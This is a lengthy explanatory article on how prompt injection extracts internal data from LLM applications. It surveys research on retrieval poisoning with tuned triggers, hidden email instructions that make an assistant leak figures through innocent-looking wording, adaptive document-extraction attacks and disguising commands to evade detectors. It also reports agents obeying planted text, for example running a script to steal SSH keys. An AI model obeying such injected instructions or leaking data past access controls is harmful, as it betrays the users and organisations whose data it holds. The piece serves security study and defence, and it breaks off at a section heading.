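# How prompt injection extracts internal data from LLM applications that use retrieval, fine-tuning or lookup tools

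## How an LLM application is given internal data

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. An LLM is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing a likely next fragment and appending it. An LLM application is ordinary software built around such a model, such as a chat assistant for a company's staff or an agent (a model that acts through tools) that handles a mailbox. Many organisations connect these applications to internal data, meaning documents, messages and records that only some people inside the organisation may read. This makes the applications far more useful for work, but it also means that anyone who can add text to the model's input can try to have the data repeated or sent out.

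### One sequence of tokens

A chat application shows its user separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models, describes the conversion. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's directions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. A template then joins the list into one string, with control tokens to mark where messages begin or end. These tokens differ between models, even those trained from the same base model, and they work only because the model was trained on many examples of them. If the application omits the control tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

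When an application uses internal data, the sequence also includes document passages and search results. All the text a model receives for one answer is called its context. Developers intend the role markers to establish which parts of the context have more authority. The model should prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and use text from tools as information without following instructions in it.

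Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the markers have that effect inside the model in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside the marker for tool output, as happens when a tool returns a web page containing a command. If the markers determined the role, the classifier's "user" reading should have dropped to about zero. It stayed at 76–88% across four models, and the "tool" reading never passed 20%. The models therefore represented text that sounded like a user mostly as user text, even when it was marked as tool output.

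The four models have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the figures may not hold for larger models. The "user" reading does seem to affect behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time where this reading was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

Engineers have fixed this fault before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could control the network by whistling. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says the underlying problem is the same.

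A developer can prevent SQL injection by using a parameterised query, which ensures that the database engine never treats the input as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix can be applied to LLMs, because they do not handle instructions and data differently but predict the next token from everything before it. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises developers to limit the damage it can do. His argument concerns current models and does not rule out a future design that really separates instructions from data, which Ye and colleagues list as an open problem.

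### Three places where the data can sit

An organisation can let a model use its documents by searching them and pasting the relevant passages into the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents stay in a store outside the model, and a passage enters the context for one answer only. Deleting a document from the store removes it from later answers, although OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide warns that the company's search service may return a removed file for a short while.

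Fine-tuning puts the data into the model itself. The organisation continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on access control in companies, argues that fine-tuning embeds knowledge of a field more effectively than retrieval, and that it shortens the context, which lowers the cost of each answer. Microsoft sells a fine-tuning product, so it has an interest in the first claim. The paper also warns that the weights, unlike the source documents, have no list of permitted readers. Everyone who uses the model uses the same weights, so training on several departments' files removes the separation between them. The contents can leak through memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training data, but Bhatt and colleagues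 point out that a paraphrase can leak a policy just as well.

The third arrangement is a lookup tool, a function that the model can call to search or query another system, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a code repository. The data stays in that system, and the model has none of it until a call returns a result. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary code runs it, and the result goes into the context, just as a retrieved passage does.

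Classic RAG is fairly predictable compared with a model that has lookup tools. Its store is usually a fixed collection with limited write access, and a question usually triggers one search, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). A model with lookup tools can search again after processing the first result, so text in one result can influence what it fetches next. The distinction is less clear in products. For example, OpenAI offers its document search as a tool that the model calls with its own queries, according to a post on the company's developer forum, *File_search with max num results*.

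### A RAG pipeline, step by step

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens in advance, while retrieval and generation happen for every question.

The system first splits each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as units. OpenAI's default chunk is 800 tokens long, perhaps 500 words, and overlaps the next by 400 tokens. A new chunk therefore starts every 400 tokens, and a 10,000-token report becomes 24 chunks. Every sentence appears in two chunks, except near the start and end of the document.

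An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. OpenAI says one version of its file search uses 256 numbers per chunk by default. The system stores the embeddings and their chunks in a vector database.

When a user sends a question, the same kind of model embeds the question too, and the system compares the result with the stored embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between two lists of numbers a and b. In the form that Google Cloud documents for its databases:

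cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and only the numerator has to be computed.

This lets the application search by meaning. OpenAI's guide compares three sentences with a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but has the highest cosine similarity, 65%. A sentence about a delicious moon cake scores highest on shared words (40%) and lowest on cosine similarity (28%).

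The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, the "top k". OpenAI returns 10 by default and up to 50 on request. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) writes this step as R(q, D) → D_q, where the retriever R selects a small set D_q from a collection D for a question q. The application then combines the question and the chunks into an augmented query q′ = (q, D_q), usually along with the developer's standing instructions. The model G produces the answer y = G(q′), drawing on the chunks and on whatever its weights already contain.

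Cosine similarity does not account for who wrote a chunk or who may read it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences for RAG, notes that a retrieval library such as FAISS, a common open-source tool for this kind of search, does not track document ownership or write permission. The surrounding application has to handle both. If it does not, the search returns a salary table to anyone whose question resembles it, and selects text for the context without distinguishing a stranger's from the finance department's.

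Data can leak from the store, from the chunks that a search returns, or from what users type in. Bodea and colleagues found that few of the papers they reviewed state explicitly which kind of leak their defences are meant to prevent, which makes those defences hard to compare.

### Who is attacking, and from where

The attacker's text can enter the context by two routes. In direct injection, the person using the application types it. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in content that the application later reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate, who does not use the system, hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. Willison reserves it for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls it jailbreaking when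 users trick a model into saying something embarrassing.

What the attacker gets to see matters even more for internal data. Bhatt and colleagues describe two different situations involving an employee named Bob. In the first, a company fine-tunes a model on its HR records and gives access to Bob, who isn't cleared to see those records. He types questions and reads the answers. In the second, Bob emails Alice, who has her assistant draft the reply. Bob doesn't operate the assistant and knows only that it will probably process his email.

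The first Bob is a user who lacks clearance for some of the data. He corresponds to what Arzanipour and colleagues call a black-box adversary, who can send queries and observe outputs but has no access to the model's internals. The second Bob is an outsider who can only get the application to read his text. For document stores, the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes such an attacker as "insert-only", meaning he can add documents to the collection, for example by editing a public page that the store copies, but cannot read or delete any. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes both influencing retrievable content and sending probing queries among the routes of attack. "Outsider" refers to a person's position relative to the application, so a colleague of Alice's is an outsider to her assistant if all he can do is write to her.

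The outsider's one advantage over the user without clearance is that the model works with Alice's permissions instead of his. This makes the model what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges has induced to act for them. David C describes LLMs as inherently confusable deputies.

### Three conditions for a leak to an outsider

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions an outsider needs to steal data this way. The application has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could have written), and it can communicate externally. External communication provides an exit channel, a route by which data in the context reaches someone outside, such as making a web request, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. Without an exit channel,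 an injected command might well make the model gather confidential files, but the attacker would not receive them.

A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. GitHub is a site where programmers store code in public and private repositories. A model using this server could read issues (reports that anyone can file on a public project), read the user's private repositories, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can see. An attacker could file an issue containing instructions for the model and then read the stolen material in a pull request.

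When the conditions are met, a leak is possible but not necessarily likely. Willison wrote that a planted request has "a very good chance" of working. Ye and colleagues later measured the success rate on OpenAI models from 2025, using an agent that could run commands, a local file of secrets, and a web page to summarise. A plain planted command to upload the file succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% on all of them. Willison's estimate was therefore too high for the plain command on these models but about right for the stronger attack, and attackers can use either.

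Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft between 2023 and mid-2025. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the data could leave.

That repair doesn't stop a user without clearance. Bob, using the HR model, needs no link, image or web request to get the data out, because the application delivers its answer to him. No vendor can remove that channel without removing the product. He doesn't need anyone else's text in the context either, since his own question can draw out the data. He may not even intend an attack. Bhatt and colleagues stress that restricted information can surface in routine use, when an employee asks an ordinary question and the model answers it from records the employee was never allowed to open.

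An outsider can sometimes receive the model's output too, as Bob does when Alice sends him her draft. Each document the application retrieves has an access control list (ACL) of the people and groups allowed to read it. If the application checks these lists for Alice but not for Bob, her email can disclose the documents' contents to him. Alice may not catch the leak by reading the draft first because, according to Bhatt and colleagues, hidden instructions in Bob's message can make the model encode the data in wording that looks innocent to her but that he knows how to decode.

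## How an outsider's text reaches the model

Bob's email to Alice is a case of indirect injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code, and classified the possible harms, which include data theft and fraud. They also demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4.

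*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions that a planted text must meet to work. It must resemble the user's question closely enough for the search to return it, and it must then change what the model produces. An attacker who wants internal data also needs a way to get the data out, and the text may have to get past a detector too.

### Getting into the store

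A mailbox is the easiest store for an outsider to write to, because it accepts messages from anyone. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a less obvious route, in which an attacker submits a support ticket or product review that the company then adds to its chatbot's knowledge base. A wiki or shared drive normally requires an account, so the attacker is more likely to be a colleague, a contractor, or someone who persuades an employee to save a file there.

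Human readers may see nothing unusual in the document. Greshake and colleagues found that invisible instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat's sidebar, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They also describe hiding instructions in images, and planting a short text with an instruction for the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

The indexing software embeds the planted text alongside the internal documents, perhaps long before anyone asks a question that retrieves it. One document can then affect every user who asks such a question, and a filter that checks only what users type never examines it.

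### Competing for a place in the results

A search returns only the k chunks most similar to the question, so a planted text must rank above almost every legitimate document to reach the model. This is difficult because an instruction to send out a file has little in common with, for example, a question about travel expenses.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early demonstration that attackers could get their own texts retrieved. Its attack added five texts per target question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The aim was to spread false answers rather than steal data. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when the retrieved results include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

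Many tests of indirect injection did not check whether a search would find the malicious text. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), some had the user ask about the latest email and made sure that it was the malicious one, while others used a store that held a single malicious text. Chang and colleagues instead used 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and 100 ordinary questions for each. For every question, they added one malicious document and checked whether it was among the top five results, a measure called Recall@5. Plain injected instructions never appeared in the top five.

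They then put a short string of tokens, a "trigger", in front of the instruction. If q is the question, d the instruction, x the trigger and E the embedding model, the planted document's score is:

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x + d))

Here "+" means joining two texts. The document gets into the top five when f(x) exceeds the score of the fifth-best legitimate document. The attacker can't see the other documents, so Chang and colleagues searched for the trigger with the highest score. Their program samples random strings, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples again from a distribution shifted towards them. It only needs to submit text to the embedding model and receive embeddings, so it works without access to the model's internals. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost $0.21 per question.

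On seven of the collections, triggers of 5 to 10 tokens put the malicious document in the top five almost every time. Collections of millions of documents were no safer than small ones. The attack's success depended on how well the legitimate documents matched the question. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best legitimate document scored 0.82 on average where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A company's store is therefore most vulnerable on questions that its own documents answer poorly.

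The attack is much less reliable if the attacker tunes the trigger on a different embedding model from the one the target uses. Triggers made with one small open model got into the top five results only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's model. Triggers made with OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the models tested.

A much cruder method, copying the question into the planted document, can also work. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five such documents per question. With a small pretrained embedding model, at least one of the five reached the top ten results for every question in both collections. Adding an injected instruction to the documents lowered this to 98.8% of questions in one collection and made no difference in the other. Chang and colleagues had found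 repeating the question much less effective, with a Recall@5 of about 20% on the ArguAna collection. One likely reason is that they compared methods using short prefixes of equal length, whereas ArguAna's questions average 193 words.

An outsider will rarely know the exact wording of a question but may well guess its subject. Sung and colleagues tested this on 162 long questions, using a hybrid search that combines similarity of meaning with keyword matching. Planted documents containing two of a question's significant words, chosen at random and making up about a fifth of them, reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, the rate rose to 89.5%.

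In the experiments in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), however, hybrid search blocked every attack that used the embedding model's gradients to tune the planted documents. The two results are compatible because keyword matching lowers the rank of text tuned to an embedding model, which may share few words with the question, but raises the rank of text that repeats the question's words. Sung and colleagues' hybrid used an older statistical method to match meaning, so the exact rates may differ in a modern product.

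Chunking and reranking also make the attacker's task harder. A reranker is a second model that scores each passage together with the question and reorders the results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives chunking, by dividing the best chunk's score by the whole document's. In their tests, rerankers reliably promoted chunks with a ratio of at least 0.70. With the smallest chunks tested, three earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, had median ratios of 0.30 to 0.34, and none of their documents reached 0.70. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack that makes each part of the document persuasive by itself, which had a ratio of 0.81 with the same chunks.

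The main version of that attack assumes the attacker has open models from the same family as the target's. Chunking may also offer little protection against a short email, which can fit in one chunk.

A test can also make a model look safer than it is if nobody checks that the model retrieved the malicious text. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes an evaluation of 21 models that recorded no data theft in 210 runs. The document store was empty, so the agents never retrieved the malicious text. With the store loaded, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant sent data to the attacker: 2.5 Flash in 1 of 10 runs, 2.5 Pro in 5, and the newer 3.1 Pro Preview in all 10.

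### From retrieval to obedience

Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after the search retrieved their planted texts. They used a real employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email, and had a model generate ten questions the employee might ask. For each question, they added one malicious email. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One of the attacker's aims was to make the assistant run a script that stole the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

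The malicious email reached the top five results for every question in this test, even when it only repeated the user's question. But a single GPT-4o agent with access to all the tools ran the script in only 2–4% of trials. When several agents shared the work, the rate rose to 80% with the strongest version of the email. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email that prompted it. So whether a retrieved instruction succeeds depends on the application's design as well as the model.

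### The meeting on 7 May

Alice selects Bob's email herself when she asks for a reply to it, so it does not have to rank in any search. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, the search even helps Bob.

Bob emails Alice to propose a meeting and asks her to suggest a day. His email also contains a hidden request, perhaps in white text on a white background, to look up Project X's revenue in millions and suggest the date with that number. Alice tells her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant embeds her request together with Bob's email, including the hidden text, and searches her mailbox for related material, where it finds that the project's revenue is $7 million. The model drafts a friendly reply suggesting 7 May. Alice approves it, and Bob learns the revenue from the date.

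Alice doesn't catch this when she reviews the draft because it is a good answer to the email she can see. It contains no revenue figure, and she has no reason to connect a date in May with Project X. To notice the leak, she would have to find the hidden request or know what the assistant had looked up. A filter that scans outgoing mail for financial data would struggle for the same reason. If the assistant sends replies by itself, Alice doesn't review them at all.

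The assistant also can't refuse every emailed request for revenue figures, because Alice's manager might send a legitimate one in much the same words. The requests differ in who sends them, so Bhatt and colleagues would give the model only material that Bob is also allowed to read.

This code uses a day of the month, so it can express only the numbers 1 to 31. It would work for $7 million but not for $70 million. A longer reply would leave room for a more elaborate code, if the model could apply it correctly.

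A shared document can also carry the injected request. Bob hides his request in a report that he and Alice are writing together. When Alice asks the assistant to improve the text, it may take information from files that only she can open and put it in a plausible sentence. Bob reads that sentence when he later opens the report, so Alice doesn't have to send him anything.

### Microsoft's email challenge

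The example shows how such an attack could work, but not how often it would succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports some figures from a public contest that Microsoft ran. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct texts.

Each participant wrote an email to the user of a simulated assistant. The email went into a mailbox of synthetic messages, and the simulated user then made a fixed request. The participant had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address, without being able to see its output. There were four levels:

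- In Level 1, the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which was the attacker's.
- In Level 2, the user asked for a summary of the ten latest, with the attacker's in the middle.
- In Level 3, the user asked about a project, and a search chose the ten most relevant emails.
- Level 4 also used a search, and the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

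The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Microsoft tested four defences separately and then all together. Spotlighting marks the email text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's text classifier for injections. An LLM judge is another model prompted to flag injections. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after it processes the emails, looking for signs that its task has changed.

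The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many passed each stage:

| Stage | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the model's context | 362,000 | 98% |
| No detector flagged it | 180,000 | 49% |
| The assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 1.9% |
| The address was correct | 6,100 | 1.6% |
| The content was also correct | 3,000 | 0.8% |

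Retrieval looks easier in the first row than it was, because Levels 1 and 2 always included the attacker's email. The second row includes submissions against spotlighting alone, which has no detector to evade.

The sharpest drop is between evading the detectors and getting the assistant to act. Only 4% of the undetected emails produced a tool call, compared with about 19% of the detected ones. Emails that could get the assistant to act were evidently also easier to detect. Among the detected emails, 21,400 got every detail right, so the detectors stopped about seven of every eight emails that would otherwise have succeeded.

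A success rate below 1% per email is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the teams that eventually succeeded. On Level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier did so, as did 32% of those facing the LLM judge and 17% of those facing all the defences at once. Teams that beat the classifier failed an average of 89 times first, and those that beat the judge failed an average of 506 times. The contest told participants which stages each email had passed, which a real attacker might not know.

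The top teams often imitated the control tokens that mark a new user message. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's role largely from how it sounds. Other successful emails read like ordinary office messages, such as a colleague asking for a quick confirmation. Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the text classifiers on all the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool. The classifiers caught only 60–68% of them, while the judge caught 99.4%.

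In the second phase, Microsoft strengthened the defences and used only Levels 1 and 2. No submission beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. Because Microsoft changed several defences at once, the result does not show which change was responsible. With the contest's original settings, using every detector together also wrongly flagged 10% of a sample of 1,000 genuine Enron emails.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed contest emails on newer models, counting any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success. The success rate was 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. They also had a model write 500 new emails based on the techniques that had worked in the contest. Ninety of these succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the new emails after seeing how either model responded, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more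 often.

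## Extracting documents from a retrieval system

If a document store contains HR records that Bob isn't cleared to see, and the application searches it without checking who is asking, he can get them by asking. The main limit is how much he can get from each query. Each answer draws on only a few chunks, so copying a large part of the store takes hundreds or thousands of queries.

Studies of this attack usually assume a black-box attacker who can guess the document store's general subject. Product descriptions often reveal the subject, according to *Connect the Dots* (2026), which also considers an attacker who uses one harmless query to find it out.

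### Two parts of a query

The search returns chunks that resemble the query, so part of the query has to resemble documents the attacker doesn't have yet. The rest of the query tells the model to repeat the retrieved text. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls these parts the information and the command. The attacker changes the information with every query but can keep the command the same. This is direct injection because the attacker types the command into the query.

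Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that such queries could extract private data. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, showed that the information part need not be chosen carefully. They used 230 long questions from WikiQA, a public collection, because its questions were outdated and unlikely to concern anything in the store. The search still returned the nearest chunks, and the command led the models to repeat them. All the 70-billion-parameter models they tested reproduced the retrieved text with word-overlap scores above 80 out of 100.

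### Choosing the next query

A fixed list of questions often brings back chunks the attacker already has. Later attacks are adaptive, using earlier answers to choose the next query.

In *RAG-Thief*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced an attack of the same name that uses each chunk it recovers to find the text around it. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a small local model writes what might come before and after the chunk, and these guesses become the next queries. The guesses only have to resemble the neighbouring passages closely enough for the search to return them.

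Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, used keywords instead. Their program keeps a list of keywords, each with a relevance score r. It picks a few at random, with probabilities proportional to eʳ, and has a small open-source model write a passage about them. It then adds one of four stock commands and sends the query, trying the next command if the answer contains no chunks. To find duplicates, the program compares the embeddings of new and old chunks, so a chunk with a few altered words still counts as one it already has. It then updates the list:

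- A keyword from a new chunk joins the list with the highest score any keyword currently has.
- A keyword that occurs in a duplicate chunk loses points, down to a minimum of zero.
- Every other keyword keeps its score.

For example, if "invoices" has a score of 2 and "travel" has a score of 1, the program picks "invoices" 73% of the time. If "invoices" then returns duplicates and loses a point, the two become equally likely. The attack runs on a home computer and ends when every score is zero.

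A program that asks about invoices gets chunks about invoices, which supply more keywords about invoices. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, tried to break this loop by estimating how much of the store each topic takes up. Their program groups the keywords by meaning, treats the size of each group as a sign of the topic's share, and gradually reduces the weight of topics that come up often. It then drafts queries on topics that are far apart in meaning and scores each draft:

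score = w × (1 − J)

Here w is the combined weight of the draft's topics, and J is their overlap with the topics of the most similar earlier query, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same topics). The program sends a reworded version of the highest-scoring draft.

With 250 queries to a store of medical consultations, ALDEN recovered 574 distinct chunks and the Pirates attack 445. Zeng and colleagues' method made the model repeat 650 chunks, but only 103 of them were distinct. The model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, so these totals are weak evidence about current models. The ranking of the attacks may apply better to them, because the search depends on the query rather than on the model that writes the answer.

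*Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to systems that retrieve and return images. Each query is a picture that blends one of the attacker's own images with one recovered earlier. The program is more likely to reuse a recovered image if it has led to new ones. The attacker puts the command inside the picture and sends harmless text with it, so a filter that reads only the text would miss the command. In runs of 2,500 queries, the program reconstructed up to 611 distinct radiology images and reached up to 5.6 times as many items as a non-adaptive version. An outsider could plant such a picture for someone else to submit, but would not see the results and so could not adapt the attack.

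### Coverage times compliance

Earlier researchers had tested these attacks on different systems and with different numbers of queries. In *LeakDojo* (May 2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared six of the attacks under the same conditions. They tested fourteen models, including six models on all four datasets: 5,183 scientific documents, 3,633 medical documents, 57,638 financial documents and 577,401 Enron emails. Each document or email was a single chunk. The attacker had 200 queries and the search returned up to five chunks for each, so an attack could recover at most 1,000 chunks.

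With N queries and k chunks per query, the three main measures are:

- Coverage is the number of distinct chunks the search returned, divided by k × N.
- Compliance is the share of the N queries for which the answer repeated at least one retrieved chunk. An answer repeats a chunk if it contains more than half of the chunk's words in the same order.
- Leakage is the number of distinct chunks that the answers repeated, divided by k × N.

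Zhang and colleagues found that leakage roughly equals coverage times compliance. Two of the attacks on the Enron emails illustrate this, with each figure averaged over three versions of the retrieval system.

| Attack | Model | Compliance × coverage | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates | GPT-5.1 | 0.990 × 0.857 = 0.848 | 0.832 |
| Pirates | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.120 × 0.754 = 0.090 | 0.068 |
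| RAG-Thief | GPT-5.1 | 0.040 × 0.576 = 0.023 | 0.033 |
| RAG-Thief | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.973 × 0.748 = 0.728 | 0.644 |

In the Pirates attack on GPT-5.1, the search returned 857 different emails and the model repeated 832 of them. DeepSeek-V3 received 754 but repeated only 68. The searches did about equally well, so nearly all of the difference comes from whether the model followed the attack's command. DeepSeek-V3 is not safe in general, because it mostly followed the command in the RAG-Thief attack, while GPT-5.1 mostly did not.

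The two factors multiply because they are largely independent. Zhang and colleagues paired each attack's method of choosing queries with each attack's command, using the scientific documents and a small model, Qwen-3-8B. With the Pirates queries, coverage stayed between 62.3% and 63.4% whatever the command, while leakage ranged from 29.8% to 63.2%. RAG-Thief's command produced the highest leakage, compared with 56.3% for the Pirates attack's own command. The factors are not fully independent, since coverage with another method of choosing queries varied from 18.5% to 48.1% depending on the command.

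The match is also close partly because a model can only repeat chunks that the search returned, so when compliance is near 100%, leakage will usually be close to coverage. The DeepSeek-V3 result for Pirates is a better test, and its product is a third too high. The product overestimates leakage because it assumes that each compliant answer repeats all five chunks, but a query counts towards compliance even if the answer repeats only one. The error was much larger in a separate experiment with questions from a standard benchmark. On the scientific documents, Qwen-3-32B had a compliance of 26.0% and a coverage of 82.8%, for a product of 21.5%, but the measured leakage was 5.9%. The 52 successful queries extracted 59 chunks, or about one each.

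These percentages are not shares of the whole store. The 832 emails that GPT-5.1 repeated are about 0.14% of the Enron collection. In a longer run, the Pirates attack covered 30.4% of a store after 500 queries, 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. That store must have been one of the two small ones, because 6,000 queries return at most 30,000 chunks. A large store is therefore hard to copy in full, but its size doesn't protect a particular record if Bob knows what to ask for.

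The size of the document collection also affects how much an adaptive attack improves on a non-adaptive one. On the medical documents, with Gemini 3 Flash, coverage was 50.5% for the adaptive Pirates attack and 37.2% for Zeng and colleagues' non-adaptive attack. On the Enron emails, coverage was 88.4% and 87.4%, respectively. The Enron collection has half a million emails, so 200 queries seldom return the same one twice, and an adaptive method has little to improve.

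Adaptive attacks can also be expensive. RAG-Thief used about 580,000 output tokens in a run against the Enron emails, and Pirates used about 11,500. *SNAPRAG* (2026) criticises recent attacks that use a separate LLM to write their queries, because the LLM adds cost and makes the success rate less predictable. Its own attack changes individual tokens instead.

### Which models and systems leak more

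Zhang and colleagues found that compliance correlated across the models with scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). This is unsurprising, since the attack's command is itself an instruction.

These two values imply that the correlation was calculated from about 13 models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be very weak or very strong. Seven of the models that Zhang and colleagues list are versions of Qwen, and related models provide less evidence than independent ones. The correlation suggests that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more, but it can't show that improving this ability causes leakage.

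A model's IFEval score is a weak predictor of whether it will comply with an extraction attack. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3-235B have similar scores, 86.3 and 85.2, but in Zeng and colleagues' attack on the Enron emails, GPT-5.1 complied with 84.5% of the queries and Qwen-3-235B with 0.5%. *RAGLeak* (2026) notes that safety training and later fine-tuning can also reduce compliance, which gives an attacker a reason to plant a backdoor in the model instead.

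Zhang and colleagues also tested three common additions to a retrieval system, including a rewriter and a reranker. A rewriter is a model that turns the user's question into several versions before the search. On average, the rewriter raised coverage and made it less variable, so even a badly designed attack found more. Coverage rose from about 52% to 69% on the medical documents but fell from 83% to about 79% on the scientific ones. The reranker made no significant difference to leakage (r = −0.186, p = 0.117).

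A summariser, which extracts the relevant parts of each chunk before the main model receives them, usually cut leakage sharply. For Gemma-3-27B on the financial documents, leakage fell from 39.2% to 8.5%. But the answers became less faithful, meaning the retrieved documents supported less of each answer. The faithfulness score fell from 89.6 to 78.5 in that test, and from 86.4 to 41.4 on the scientific documents. More generally, the systems with the most faithful answers tended to leak more.

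The summariser may also prevent less leakage than the results suggest, because the leakage measure counts only text that closely matches a chunk. A one-line summary of an HR file can include the salary that Bob wanted and still not count as a leak.

### Detecting the request

Most of these commands are easy to recognise because they contain words such as "repeat" or "verbatim". Zhang and colleagues tested an intent detector, GPT-4.1-mini prompted to look for attempts to steal data. If it classified a query as unsafe, the system removed the malicious part and processed the rest. In a test with DeepSeek-V3 and the financial documents, the detector cut leakage from 57.5% to 0.2% for an attack based on Qi and colleagues' command, and kept it at or below 2.0% for every other attack.

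Zhang and colleagues then disguised the command by presenting the copying as part of a harmless-looking task. With the detector still running, leakage rose to 59.6%, slightly more than the original attack had achieved with no detector. The detector had therefore been responding mainly to the wording. Nobody had adjusted it to recognise the disguise, so the result doesn't show how well a better detector could do.

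Two ready-made classifiers also failed to prevent extraction. Prompt Guard 2, a small model trained to recognise injections, cut leakage from the plain attack to 0.1%, but a second disguised version still leaked 47.2%. Llama Guard 3, a general moderation model, had little effect even on the plain attack, which leaked 56.8%.

A filter on the answers helped more. It blocked any answer that overlapped too closely with the retrieved text, and together with the intent detector it reduced the disguised attack from 59.6% to 26.5%. The filter may have missed some copied text because it measured overlap with the F1 score, which combines the share of the document found in the answer with the share of the answer that comes from the document. Suppose the filter compares the answer with one document at a time, and the answer copies five documents of equal length in full. For each document, the first share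 is 100% but the second is 20%. The F1 score is 0.33, below the filter's limit of 0.5.

### Extraction by ordinary questions

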